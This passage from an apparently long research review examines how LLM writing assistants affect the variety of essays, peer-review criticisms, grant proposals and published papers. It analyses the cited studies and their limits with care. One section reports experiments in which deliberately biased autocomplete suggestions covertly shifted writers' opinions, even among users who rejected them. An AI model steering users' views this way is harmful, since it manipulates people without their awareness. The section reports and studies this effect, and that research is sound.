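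This result can be consistent with the finding that writing styles converged, because the two studies measured different kinds of variety. Moon and colleagues measured how varied the vocabulary was, whereas Sourati and colleagues measured how much texts differed from one another in complexity. In the data from Sourati and colleagues, average complexity rose while the differences shrank. Texts can all acquire a richer vocabulary while becoming more alike.

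Admissions essays could have changed over the same years for other reasons, so comparing earlier and later statements does not by itself show that ChatGPT was responsible. Moon and colleagues therefore ran three controlled experiments, in which AI use produced the same combination of richer wording and less varied ideas. The likely reason they identified is that varied wording tends to go with varied ideas when people write without help, but this relationship was weaker or reversed in LLM writing.

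Raters did not notice the loss. Even when they considered many essays together, they judged the later ones more creative because of their richer vocabulary. If the same is true of research writing, forum members could think posts were becoming livelier and more original while the range of arguments narrowed.

Personal statements may be an extreme case of convergence, because applicants can write about almost anything and all want to impress the same kind of reader. A paper's results section has less room to converge because it has to report what the experiment found. Conceptual arguments, which make up much of the discussion on alignment forums, are closer to personal statements in how freely writers can choose what to say.

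### Suggestions that change the writer's opinion

An assistant can change what a writer believes as well as the text. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph about whether social media is good for society. Those whose assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write in agreement with that side, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

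*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026, *Science Advances*) followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 participants wrote about standardized testing in education. One group wrote without help. A second saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could accept them by pressing tab. A third read a list of the model's arguments before writing, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the arguments from that of writing with the model.

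Afterwards, the people who had seen the suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote without help, a difference of about an eighth of the scale's range. The list of arguments had a weaker effect. Even the roughly 30% of participants who never accepted a suggestion shifted, so an assistant can influence writers who don't use its words.

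The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who saw a model's biased suggestions moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, while the control group didn't move. Neither warning some participants about the bias before they wrote nor telling others immediately afterwards reduced the shift. Most people who saw the suggestions considered the assistant reasonable and balanced.

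These experiments are good evidence that suggestions can move opinions, but the researchers built in the bias on purpose and measured its effect right after the task. Any bias in ordinary assistants is less deliberate, but it may still have a similar effect if popular models lean the same way on a question, since they would then push many users in one direction. Researchers probably hold firmer opinions about their own speciality than members of the public do about fracking, and it is unclear how far an assistant could change their minds.

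### Who supplies the ideas?

Three experiments published in 2024 started much of the concern about how LLMs affect groups of writers. According to Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, the experiments found that different people's work became more similar whether they received ideas from an LLM (Doshi and Hauser), brainstormed with one (Anderson and colleagues) or wrote with one (Padmakumar and He). *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) adds that raters found Doshi and Hauser's AI-assisted stories more creative individually, although the stories were more alike as a group. Later experiments confirm that variety tends to fall when the model supplies the ideas, but they also find conditions in which it falls little or not at all.

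Dong and Yakura asked native and second-language speakers of English to invent metaphors. Some worked alone, and some received suggestions for both the metaphor and a short explanation of it. The rest had to think of their own metaphor first and received suggestions only for the explanation. The table gives the average similarity between each metaphor's embedding and the centre of all the others on its topic, so a lower number means the group's metaphors were more varied.

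| Help from the model | Native speakers | Second-language writers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Metaphor and explanation | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Explanation only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Suggested metaphors made both groups clearly less varied. People who thought of their own metaphors stayed about as varied as people who had no help, since the small differences between the first and last rows could be due to chance.

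The last condition is weak evidence that polishing is safe, because the model never changed the metaphors, so they had little reason to converge. When Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the comparison, this group's responses were more uniform than those of people without help, and at least as uniform as those of people who received suggested metaphors. Dong and Yakura interpret this as a convergence of style. However, embeddings mix style with content, and an explanation of why a metaphor fits is the closest thing in this experiment to a supporting argument, so the reasons may have become more alike too.

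Timing seems to matter too. Dong and Yakura cite two studies in which people who worked out their own ideas before consulting a model kept more original ideas than people who started with it. But writers have a reason to start with the model, since an independent panel of 351 people rated work as more creative when the model had suggested the metaphor. As with the two firms in the hiring model, a choice that helps each person can make the group worse off.

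*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which humans and an AI agent worked together on creative hypotheses and stories. The hypotheses and stories were both more varied when the agent supplied the ideas and humans wrote the final text than when the roles were reversed. Compared with work by humans alone, the first arrangement produced more varied hypotheses but slightly less varied stories.

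This is hard to reconcile with the simple rule that people should supply the ideas and let a model do the writing. The likely explanation is that an agent writing the whole text can change or drop an idea, which the model in the metaphor experiment could not do. An author who starts from a model's list of hypotheses but judges them independently may preserve more variety than one who gives a model a few notes and posts its draft. The wider range of hypotheses is useful only if some of the additional ones are worth testing.

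The same experiment also tested an agent with a broader mixture of ways to respond, which gave more variety in most settings. In several of them, variety was highest when only some of the group used the agent. Perhaps the agent added ideas that people would not have had, while those working without it kept supplying their own. A community where only some people use assistants could therefore be more varied than one where everyone does.

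Using a second assistant may also help keep writers' ideas varied. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had people write essays with no LLM, with one general assistant or with two assistants in different roles. LLM assistance improved essay quality, and using two assistants preserved more variety of ideas than using one. The two assistants were also different models, so it is unclear whether the roles or the second model caused this difference.

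Kumar and colleagues also found a problem that could affect any experiment of this kind. In a companion study of mathematics, only 315 of the 614 participants they recruited online passed the checks for attention and authenticity. They attribute the failures largely to automated agents on recruitment platforms. If some participants in a "no AI" group secretly use a model, the group will look more like the assisted one, and the experiment will underestimate the assistant's effect.

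### Writing in a second language

Abdulhai and colleagues recruited only native speakers, so their happiness study can't show what an assistant does for researchers who have to argue in a foreign language. Without an assistant, these researchers may write a clumsy post that others ignore, or not post at all. Dong and Yakura cite earlier studies in which LLM help narrowed the gap between native and second-language writers in writing and creative expression.

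The community may also benefit if assistants bring more second-language writers into a discussion. In the metaphor experiment, these writers were a more varied group than the native speakers, both without AI and when the model helped only with explanations. Their arguments could add more variety than the uniform prose takes away. The experiments described here would miss this benefit because everyone in them had agreed to write, whereas in a real forum some people may take part only because they have an assistant.

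Letting people think in their own language may also help. In the two conditions with AI, 84 of the 228 second-language writers worked with the model in a language other than English and had it translate the result. Their metaphors were the most varied, with an average similarity of 0.421, compared with 0.427 for second-language writers who used English and 0.442 for native speakers. Dong and Yakura treat this result as exploratory, and the writers chose which language to use, so the difference may come from the writers themselves.

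When the model suggested the metaphors, the gap between native and second-language writers shrank from 0.024 to 0.006, but the change was not statistically significant. If the change is real, the suggestions may have cancelled out what the second-language writers added. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, an earlier version of the admissions essay study, found particularly large shifts among applicants from racial and linguistic minorities. These applicants may have used ChatGPT more, or it may have had a stronger effect on how they write.

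eWeek's *AI Writing Assistants Guilty of 'Cultural Stereotyping and Language Homogenization'* describes a Cornell study of 118 people from the United States and India. Participants who had an assistant wrote texts that were more similar to one another than those who didn't. The Indian participants also spent more time correcting suggestions that did not fit their culture, which offset part of the time the tool was supposed to save.

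Polishing also removes some clues about who wrote a text. In Sourati and colleagues' study, automated classifiers were about six points worse at inferring traits such as an author's age, politics and personality after an LLM had rewritten the text. Psychologists who study those traits lose information, but a researcher whose English usually marks them as a foreigner may welcome the change, because readers have one less reason to judge the argument by its author.

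## Do reviewers who use language models find fewer different problems?

If an assistant suggests the same criticisms to all three reviewers of a paper, the author gets less scrutiny than three people working independently would provide. Gusev looked for signs of this in about 510,000 reviews of 157,000 papers. The reviews came from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three largest machine learning conferences that publish their reviews, and from five journal sources covering medicine, biology, physics and geoscience.

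### Counting shared criticisms

Gusev used an LLM, GPT-6 Luna, to list every problem raised in each review, one review at a time, leaving out praise and neutral remarks. Two complaints counted as separate problems if the paper's authors would need to fix or answer them separately. Gusev then gave the model only the lists from all the reviews of one paper, and it grouped the entries that described the same problem in the same part of the paper.

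The grouping rules were strict. If one reviewer objected that the authors tested only models of up to 3 billion parameters, and another that they never showed a benefit for larger models, those objections would count as one shared problem. But if both reviewers complained about a missing comparison and named different rival methods, their complaints would count as two separate problems, because the authors would have to run two experiments.

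The critique overlap of two reviews A and B is the number of problems they share, divided by the number in the shorter list:

o(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|).

Gusev measured the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of problems they share by the number in the review that lists fewer. If one review lists seven problems, another lists five, and they share one, their overlap is 1/5, or 20%. If a long review includes every problem in a short one, their overlap is 100%, even if the long review lists ten more. Gusev averaged the overlap over all pairs of reviews of each paper, and then over papers.

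In the first step, the model picked up 96.7% of the 1,930 separate criticisms that people had already identified in 218 reviews from Nature-family journals. Nobody has checked the second step against human judgment, which is the main weakness of the study. Instead, Gusev compared Luna's groups with those of three other LLMs. A majority of the three agreed with 84% of Luna's matches, and Luna found 78% of the majority's matches. When each of the four models did both steps by itself on a test set, the average overlap ranged from 10.9% to 14.8%, so the true level is uncertain. However, all four found a large rise at ICLR between the 2026 and 2027 cycles. They also found almost no overlap between reviews of different papers (1% or less), so they were not matching complaints indiscriminately, though they could still share a mistake that people would not make.

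### More repetition at ICLR and elsewhere

The near-doubling of critique overlap at ICLR looks less dramatic next to the number of problems that authors heard about.

| ICLR reviews, average | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems per review | 7.20 | 7.31 |
| Problems shared by two reviews of a paper | 0.61 | 1.10 |
| Critique overlap | 12.0% | 21.3% |
| Different problems in three reviews | 19.92 | 18.98 |
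| New problems added by a third review | 6.12 | 5.46 |

In 2026, a pair of reviewers shared about 0.6 problems on average. A year later, the average was slightly more than one. A third review still added more than five problems that the other two had missed, though this was 11% fewer than the year before. Three reviews together raised about 5% fewer different problems. Reviewers listed as many problems as before, so the number of different problems fell because reviewers repeated each other more.

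The harm from losing one problem in twenty depends on whether the missing problem is a typo or a broken proof. Gusev did not judge which criticisms were correct or important, so we can't tell from this study which kind was lost. The extra repetition isn't just boilerplate, because overlap still rose from 11.1% to 20.6% when Gusev kept only criticisms that named something specific in the paper, such as a table or a theorem. Reviewers increasingly pointed to the same specific things, possibly because they were all finding the paper's real weaknesses.

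The 2026 and 2027 reviews are comparable in that both sets date from the discussion phase, before reviewers had settled on final versions. Only the final reviews are available for earlier years, so the 9.1% overlap in 2025 is not a clean baseline for 2026. However, ICLR's review form asked for "weaknesses" in 2026 and "critical weaknesses" in 2027, and reviewers who concentrate on the most serious problems might agree more with or without an LLM. Gusev lists the new wording but does not test its effect. The 2023 form did affect the results. It had a separate field that asked every reviewer about clarity, quality, novelty and reproducibility, and deleting that field from the reviews lowers their overlap by 1.1 points. That is far less than the 9.3-point rise in 2027, but the new wording is a different kind of change and could have had a larger effect.

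Overlap also rose at other venues, where ICLR's form can't be the cause. It rose from 8.4% in 2025 to 11.6% in 2026 at ICML, although ICML also changed its form, and from 8.0% in 2024 to 9.1% in 2025 at NeurIPS. Among the journals, which are outside machine learning, it rose most at F1000 and its sister platforms, where the 2026 figure was 5.8 points above the 2019–2023 average, and at PLOS, where it was 2.5 points above. Overlap at both rose every year from 2024. It changed little at the other three sources, and at *BMC Medicine* it was slightly lower in 2024–2025 than before. No other venue had an increase as large as ICLR's in 2027.

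### Comparing reviews of the same paper

Many things change from year to year, so Gusev also compared reviews of the same paper. Some papers have an obvious flaw that every reviewer mentions. If those papers also happened to attract reviewers who use LLMs, LLM-flagged reviews would overlap more than the rest even if LLMs had no effect. Gusev took papers with at least two flagged and two unflagged reviews and, for each paper, subtracted the overlap between the unflagged reviews from the overlap between the flagged ones.

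At ICLR, flagged pairs overlapped 3.0 points more than unflagged pairs in 2024–2025 and 4.5 points more in 2026–2027. The gap was 4.7 points at NeurIPS and 4.0 at ICML. The 4.5-point figure may understate the gap in 2027. The method requires four reviews per paper, and most ICLR papers had only three that year, so the estimate probably comes mainly from 2026 papers. A regression that also uses papers with three reviews puts the 2026–2027 gap at 7.7 points.

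Few journal papers have four reviews, so Gusev used the same kind of regression for the journal reviews. Across the five sources, two flagged reviews of a paper overlapped by 5.4 points more than two unflagged ones. The gap was clear at F1000, PLOS and Copernicus, a geoscience publisher. At *BMC Medicine* and the physics journals of SciPost, the estimates were too uncertain to tell whether there was a gap.

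These gaps could be an artifact of wording if similarly worded criticisms are easier to match. To test this, Gusev had Luna rewrite two human reviews for each of 600 ICLR papers from before 2023, while keeping every point. Overlap rose by 0.5 points when Luna only polished the language, and by 0.9 when it wrote each review from an outline of the criticisms. Neither increase was clearly different from zero. A second model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, gave similar results, so style can explain only part of the gaps.

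This test also suggests that reviewers who have already decided what is wrong with a paper lose little independence by having a model improve their prose. However, when Luna compared the original reviews with the polished versions, it could match only 94.7% of the problems. The rest may include matching errors and points that the edit changed.

The detector, MELD, may also give high scores to conventional reviewers, who would raise the common criticisms with or without an LLM. Such reviewers existed before ChatGPT, so Gusev took the 45% of ICLR reviews from 2020 to 2023 with the highest detector scores and treated them as flagged. Pairs of these reviews overlapped 3.3 points less than other pairs in 2020, 1.2 points less in 2021–2022, and 0.2 points more in 2023, so a high score alone does not go with more overlap. A second detector, GigaCheck, flags far fewer recent reviews than MELD, but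 it produced gaps of 2.2 and 5.4 points for the two ICLR periods.

Critique overlap also depends on the length of the lists, because it divides the number of shared problems by the length of the shorter list. Flagged ICLR reviews listed fewer problems in 2024–2025, which raises their overlap. But when Gusev compared only pairs with lists of the same lengths, the flagged pairs still shared more problems.

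None of these checks accounts for differences between the flagged and unflagged reviewers. Someone with little time or little knowledge of the topic may notice only the obvious problems and may also be more likely to use an LLM. That person's reviews would have overlapped with other people's even without an LLM. Comparing reviews of the same paper removes differences between papers, but not between reviewers, so it can't establish how much of the gap LLMs cause.

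### The rise among unflagged reviews

Overlap also rose between reviews that the detector did not flag, from 10.8% in 2026 to 14.5% in 2027. The same increase in every pair of ICLR reviews would account for 3.7 points of the 9.3-point total rise. The other 5.6 points are associated with flagged reviews, partly because pairs in which both reviews were flagged became more common (from 21% to 40% of pairs) and partly because the average overlap of such pairs rose (from 14.1% to 27.5%). Gusev describes this split of the total rise as accounting, not as an estimate of what LLMs caused.

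Undetected polishing is unlikely to explain the rise in overlap among unflagged reviews. MELD misses most polished reviews, but the rewriting test suggests that polishing hardly affects overlap. Gusev speculates that some reviewers ask an LLM what is wrong with a paper and then write up the answers in their own words. No text detector could identify these reviews, because a human wrote the text.

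The ICML survey by Kim and colleagues gives this idea some support. Among reviewers whose policy allowed only limited LLM help, 24.2% said they had used an LLM to brainstorm feedback, questions or edge cases, and 14.8% to identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses. The policy prohibited both uses. It did not mention checking technical correctness, which 40.7% said they had used an LLM to do. The survey had no question about whether these reviewers then wrote the review themselves. The change to ICLR's form could also explain the rise.

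If Gusev's guess is right, the number of reviews flagged as LLM-written is a poor measure of how much variety reviewers' criticisms have lost. A detector may flag a reviewer who has a model polish three original criticisms, but it will miss one who takes all three from a model and retypes them, even though the second reviewer's criticisms are the ones likely to duplicate somebody else's.

### What similarity scores add

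Baumann and colleagues, who argue that current AI systems should not produce reviews, reached a similar conclusion with embeddings. They compared ICLR 2026 reviews of different papers, using Pangram's labels to separate the fully AI-generated reviews from the rest. The average similarity was 0.486 among the AI-generated reviews and 0.467 among the others. The difference is small, but it appeared in all 21 subject areas and grew a little when they compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions.

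These were reviews of different papers, so the result shows that AI-generated reviews follow a more uniform pattern, not that two reviewers of one paper find the same problems. To compare reviews of the same paper, Baumann and colleagues simulated reviews of 60 ICLR papers with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average similarity between AI reviews of the same paper was 0.882, compared with 0.811 for the human reviews.

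The AI reviewers also had stock phrases. Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers contained the words "how does the method handle", while the most common phrases in the human reviews appeared for fewer than 1% of papers. But both models worked from one fixed prompt that told them what to evaluate and how to lay out the review, so some of the similarity must come from those instructions. Real reviewers who write their own prompts would probably get more varied results.

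Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings do not directly measure the variety of viewpoints or arguments, and Gusev's data show that this is a serious limitation. The embedding similarity of ICLR reviews of the same paper rose every year from 2020 to 2026, including the years before ChatGPT, but hardly moved between 2026 and 2027, when critique overlap nearly doubled. Tracking only embeddings would therefore have missed the largest change in what reviewers said. The embedding results agree with Gusev's in direction, but they add little to the case that reviewers are finding the same problems.

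### Different criteria

Reviewers who use LLMs also seem to look for different things. Abdulhai and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the strengths and weaknesses mentioned in reviews of about 9,000 ICLR 2026 papers, each of which had both a review labelled as fully human and one labelled as fully LLM-generated. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to name clarity as a weakness and 32% more likely to comment on the relevance of the research. The LLM-generated reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention scalability, meaning whether a method still works on larger problems. Differences between the papers can't explain this, because both kinds of review covered the same papers.

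Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, also found less attention to clarity, as well as to originality, in LLM-assisted ICLR reviews from 2024 and 2025, but little change at NeurIPS. Their comparison is weaker because the reviews without LLM help all predate ChatGPT, so anything else that changed over those years could be responsible. The paper also contradicts itself about replicability, which it reports as getting both more and less attention in LLM-assisted reviews.

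The change is visible in ICLR reviews as a whole. According to Gusev, complaints about clarity fell from 24% of all criticisms in 2020–2022 to 10% in 2027, and complaints about typos from 6% to 1%. Requests for a wider range of experiments rose from 13% to 18%, and requests for more statistical rigour from 2% to 7%. Complaints about writing may have fallen partly because authors now polish their papers with LLMs.

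Some of this is probably an improvement, because a request for error bars is more useful to an author than a list of typos, and machine learning papers have often included too few statistics. The reduced attention to relevance and originality is more worrying, because judging whether a result is new or worth having takes knowledge of the field that is not in the paper. Adding more reviewers will not solve this if most of them leave out the same question.

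LLMs also read parts of a paper that people skip. Gusev cites a study by Ghosh and colleagues in which LLM reviewers drew more than half of their criticisms from the appendix. In a sample of real ICLR reviews, the share of such criticisms rose from 11.3% in 2026 to 27.6% in 2027. If one reviewer uses a model to check the appendix, the panel could cover more of the paper, but if three do, they may repeat each other and neglect the main argument.

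At ICLR in 2026, pairs of one review flagged for LLM use and one unflagged review overlapped slightly more than pairs of unflagged reviews (11.9% compared with 10.8%). The overlap should have been lower if assistants mainly added criticisms that people overlook. The comparison doesn't adjust for differences between papers, and some of the unflagged reviewers may also have used LLMs, but it provides no evidence that mixing assisted and unassisted reviewers makes a panel more varied.

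LLM use affects reviewers' scores as well as their comments. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) found in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* that LLM-assisted reviewers were more lenient towards weak papers, and that the ratings in fully generated reviews were so close together that they barely separated good papers from bad ones. In the data from Abdulhai and colleagues, the average score was 4.43 in LLM-generated reviews and 4.13 in human reviews. The difference is 0.3 points, though their abstract describes it as a full point.

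Baumann and colleagues compared how well human and AI review scores predicted ICLR's decisions, using 8,015 papers that had both. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score ranks the accepted paper higher 82% of the time, and the average AI score does so 71% of the time. This doesn't prove that the AI scores were worse judgments, because most of these papers had more human reviews than AI reviews to average, and the researchers who made the decisions may have ignored reviews that looked machine-written.

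### The ICML 2026 experiment

Kim and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with the organizers of ICML 2026, which avoids the problem that people who choose to use an LLM differ from those who don't. It compared two policies. One banned any use of LLMs in reviewing. The other let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

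Of the 16,877 papers whose authors had said they would accept either policy, Kim and colleagues randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and left the other 15,191 under the permissive policy. They also randomly assigned one of the two policies to each of 1,920 reviewers who were willing to follow either, and compared the reviews on 940 papers that had at least one of these reviewers under each policy.

The choice of policy made almost no difference to acceptance rates or scores. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers moved to the policy banning language models and 26.5% of the others. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale, and reviewers were about equally confident. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer in the comparison of papers and 5.5% longer in the comparison of reviewers.

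Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviews of each paper, rated reviews of the permissive-policy papers slightly higher, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for length halved that difference. The adjustment matters because people in an earlier NeurIPS experiment, which Kim and colleagues cite, gave higher ratings to reviews that had been padded without adding useful information. The comparison of reviewers showed no difference in rated quality. The evidence that limited LLM use improves reviews is therefore weak, although 76% of the reviewers who used an LLM said that it had improved theirs.

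The experiment measured decisions, scores, confidence, length and rated quality, but not whether reviewers raised different problems. All of these measures could stay the same even if every reviewer of a paper made the same three points. The average score is also a poor test of independence. If reviewers' errors became more correlated, a panel would provide fewer independent judgments, but the errors could still cancel out over thousands of papers and leave the overall average unchanged.

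The spread of the scores is slightly more informative. If errors became more correlated and nothing else changed, panels' average scores would be too high or too low by larger amounts, and so would vary more from paper to paper. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.74 under the ban and 0.72 under the permissive policy. So there is no sign that scores became less independent, but if LLM users tended to avoid extreme ratings, that could have hidden the effect.

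### Two policies, many of the same habits

The experiment compared two policies, but in the survey more than a fifth of reviewers under the ban and more than a third of those under the permissive policy admitted breaking the rules. They often blamed heavy workloads and uncertainty about what was allowed. ICML's organizers found that 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers had broken the ban, and they rejected 497 of those reviewers' submissions. Their check could detect only some kinds of violation, so the actual number of violators may be higher.

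The rules still changed behaviour. Kim and colleagues ran a sample of reviews through Pangram's detector, which classified 52.2% of reviews as human-written for papers under the ban and 37.0% for papers under the permissive policy. These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the permissive policy could have raised critique overlap.

If the reviewers of a paper decide independently whether to use an LLM, the share of pairs in which neither review is human-written is

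(1 − 0.522)² ≈ 23% under the ban, and

(1 − 0.370)² ≈ 40% under the permissive policy.

The permissive policy therefore adds about 17 such pairs per hundred. If each of these pairs has 4.5 points more overlap than it otherwise would (Gusev's gap for ICLR in 2026–2027), average overlap rises by 0.17 × 4.5, or about 0.8 points.

This is only an illustration, because it combines two detectors (Gusev used MELD, and Kim and colleagues used Pangram), applies a gap from ICLR to ICML, and assumes that LLMs caused all of that gap. It also ignores pairs in which only one review is human-written, but including them would change little because their share is similar under the two policies (50% and 47%).

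The 52.2% figure also includes papers whose authors had insisted on the ban. For the papers that Kim and colleagues randomly moved to the ban, Pangram classified 58.8% of reviews as human-written. Using that figure instead raises the estimate to 1.0 point. Also using Gusev's larger gap of 7.7 points raises it to 1.7 points, which is still much smaller than the 9.3-point rise at ICLR.

The experiment's near-zero effects are compatible with Gusev's findings because reviewers still used LLMs a lot under both policies, and the permissive policy officially added only uses such as polishing, which seem to affect overlap least. The experiment shows that a conference can allow limited LLM help without much effect on which papers it accepts, but it didn't test what would happen if LLMs wrote all the reviews or none of them.

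The same data could probably answer the question about variety. Gusev's results imply that critique overlap varies between papers with a standard deviation of roughly ten points. A comparison of 1,686 papers with 15,191 would then have a standard error of about

√(10²/1,686 + 10²/15,191) ≈ 0.26 points,

which is small enough to detect a difference of 0.8. Outside researchers can't make this comparison, because ICML's public records do not reveal which policy applied to each review. The organizers could do it by extracting and matching the criticisms in reviews they already have.

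## Has published and funded research become narrower?

An assistant that repeats criticisms affects research that already exists, but if it also leads researchers to propose and publish more similar work, variety is lost earlier and the loss is harder to notice. Two large studies from 2026 seem to give conflicting evidence on whether this is happening. One found that grant proposals with more LLM text resemble what the agencies already fund, while the other found that most long-term trends in published papers continued after 2022 much as before.

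### Grant proposals with more LLM text

*The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied proposals to two US government agencies, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Unsuccessful proposals are normally confidential, but two large universities shared all the proposals they had submitted for 2021 to 2025, about 1,600 to NSF and 4,100 to NIH. The study also used the public abstracts of about 57,000 NSF awards and 74,000 NIH awards from the same years.

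To estimate LLM use, they took 6,000 abstracts from each agency for grants that began in 2021, before ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 condensed each abstract into bullet points and then expanded the points into a full text again. For each word, this gave the share of human sentences that contain it, p, and the share of rewritten sentences that contain it, q. If a fraction α of the sentences in a new set of texts came from an LLM, the word should appear in a share

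(1 − α)p + αq

of them. Suppose "crucial" appears in 1% of human sentences, 9% of rewritten ones and 3% of the new ones. Then α would be 25%. The actual method combines many words, choosing the α that makes the observed sentences most probable.

The estimated share of LLM text, α, was stable until late 2022 and rose sharply from 2023. Individual grants fell into two groups, one with almost no LLM text and one centred on roughly 10% to 15%. The estimate for any single grant is noisy because an abstract has few sentences. This noise would normally make associations look weaker than they are.

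Qian and colleagues measured an abstract's distinctiveness as the average distance between its embedding and those of all the abstracts the same agency had funded the year before. They ranked these distances within each year from 0 to 100, then compared grants by the same researcher, adjusting for year, field and funding amount.

Grants with more LLM text were less distinctive at both agencies, among all submitted proposals as well as among awards. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of α was associated with a drop in distinctiveness rank of about 5 percentile points for NSF awards and about 4 for NIH awards. That is a modest change for one grant, but it could matter if thousands of grants moved in the same direction. The ranks can't show whether they did, because the average rank is about 50 every year even if the whole portfolio narrows.

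The fall could also reflect wording rather than ideas. Qian and colleagues tested this with the 2021 abstracts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten and found that the rewrites were, on average, almost exactly as distinctive as the originals. This is good evidence that LLM style alone does not make an abstract more similar to human-written ones. But the test compared the rewrites with human-written grants from 2020. By 2024 and 2025, the previous year's awards also contained LLM text, so a shared style could have made new LLM-assisted abstracts more similar to them.

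The result also depends somewhat on the model that produces the rewrites. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 produced results broadly similar to those from GPT-3.5, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite the association between LLM use and distinctiveness was not statistically significant. Qian and colleagues think this is because researchers mostly used ChatGPT in the early part of the period, which is plausible.

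### The advantage at NIH

NIH was more likely to fund proposals with more LLM text. Among proposals by the same researcher, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of LLM text (α) was associated with an increase of about four percentage points in the chance of funding. NSF funding showed no clear association with LLM text.

The NIH result holds only when comparing proposals by the same researcher. Researchers did better with their more LLM-assisted proposals than with their others. Without adjusting for who wrote each proposal, the estimate was less than a third as large and not statistically significant, so proposals with a lot of LLM text were not clearly more successful overall.

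The NIH estimate is probably also less certain than it looks. The main analysis has one row for every combination of proposal, investigator and field, so 1,783 proposals become 5,632 rows. Qian and colleagues adjusted for similarities between rows that share an investigator, but this does not fully account for the same proposal's outcome being repeated under each of its investigators.

These data also don't establish that the two agencies differ. At NSF, the estimated change in the chance of success as α rises from 0 to 1 is 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.16 to 0.21. That interval includes the NIH estimate of 0.19. Proposals with higher α may well have the same advantage at NSF, but the sample of 816 proposals with a known outcome was too small to detect it.

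The agencies differ more clearly in what the grants produced. At NIH, awards with high α led to about 5% more papers than those with low α, while Qian and colleagues detected no difference at NSF. They also found no significant increase in the number of NIH papers among the 5% most cited in their field. That estimate was positive but imprecise, so it doesn't show that the extra papers were unimportant. The grants began in 2023 or 2024, and influential work may take longer to appear.

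### Words and topics in 2.5 million papers

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 to look for trends that changed after 2022. The papers were in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences.

Vocabulary clearly changed. Of 14,484 common English words, 796 became much more frequent after 2022, including "establish" and "underscore", while 199 declined, including plain words such as "good" and "happen". Another 71 rose and then fell, including "delve", which peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025. A detector built on words typical of LLM text in 2023 will therefore miss more and more LLM text. Vocabulary changed most in computer science and least in mathematics.

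The affected words make up about 7% of the common words tested. Bekkerman and colleagues call the affected vocabulary negligible because the papers contain tens of millions of different words, but most of those must be very rare. Other studies also found that the style of papers has shifted. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports that the share of medical preprints with an em dash stayed near 4% through 2023 and reached one in five in 2025. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found that the wording of preprint abstracts began to change faster after ChatGPT's release, although machine translation and editorial practice may have contributed.

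To see whether topics had narrowed as well, Bekkerman and colleagues listed the technical terms in each paper, using the titles of Wikipedia pages and sections as a dictionary. They treated each paper as a probability distribution over these terms. For two papers with distributions P and Q, and M the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon distance is

d = √(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)).

In the simplest case, shared terms make up the same fraction s of two papers and appear in the same proportions in both. The formula then reduces to d = √(1 − s), which is 1 when the papers share no terms and 0 when they match completely. The average distance between two random papers in a discipline was about 0.98, which corresponds to sharing about 4% of their terms.

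The table shows how fast the average distance changed each year, in thousandths. Negative numbers mean that papers became more alike.

| Discipline | Yearly change up to 2022 | Yearly change after 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | −1.86 | −1.13 |
| Mathematics | −0.16 | +0.25 |
| Physics | −0.27 | −0.12 |
| Health sciences | −0.18 | −0.66 |
| Life sciences | −0.15 | −0.52 |

These numbers look small because almost all pairs of papers are close to the maximum distance apart. In computer science, the average distance fell by 0.016 over the decade. In the simplified case, a fall from 0.98 to 0.964 would raise the shared fraction from 4% to 7%, which is a substantial convergence.

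Most of that convergence happened before ChatGPT, and it slowed slightly afterwards. Computer scientists' work probably converged because they moved into the same few areas. "Language model" rose from the 970th most common term in their papers in 2015 to the 28th in 2025. A field can therefore narrow a great deal because one approach succeeds, even if nobody uses an assistant to write.

The medical and biological papers are harder to interpret. Before correction, their topics seemed to narrow much faster after 2022. But many journals had begun to require standard statements about licences, competing interests and each author's contribution, which made papers look more alike whatever their topic. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 such phrases, most of this apparent narrowing disappeared. The table shows the corrected figures. The removed phrases also included "statistical analysis"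 and "study design", so the correction may have removed some real content too.

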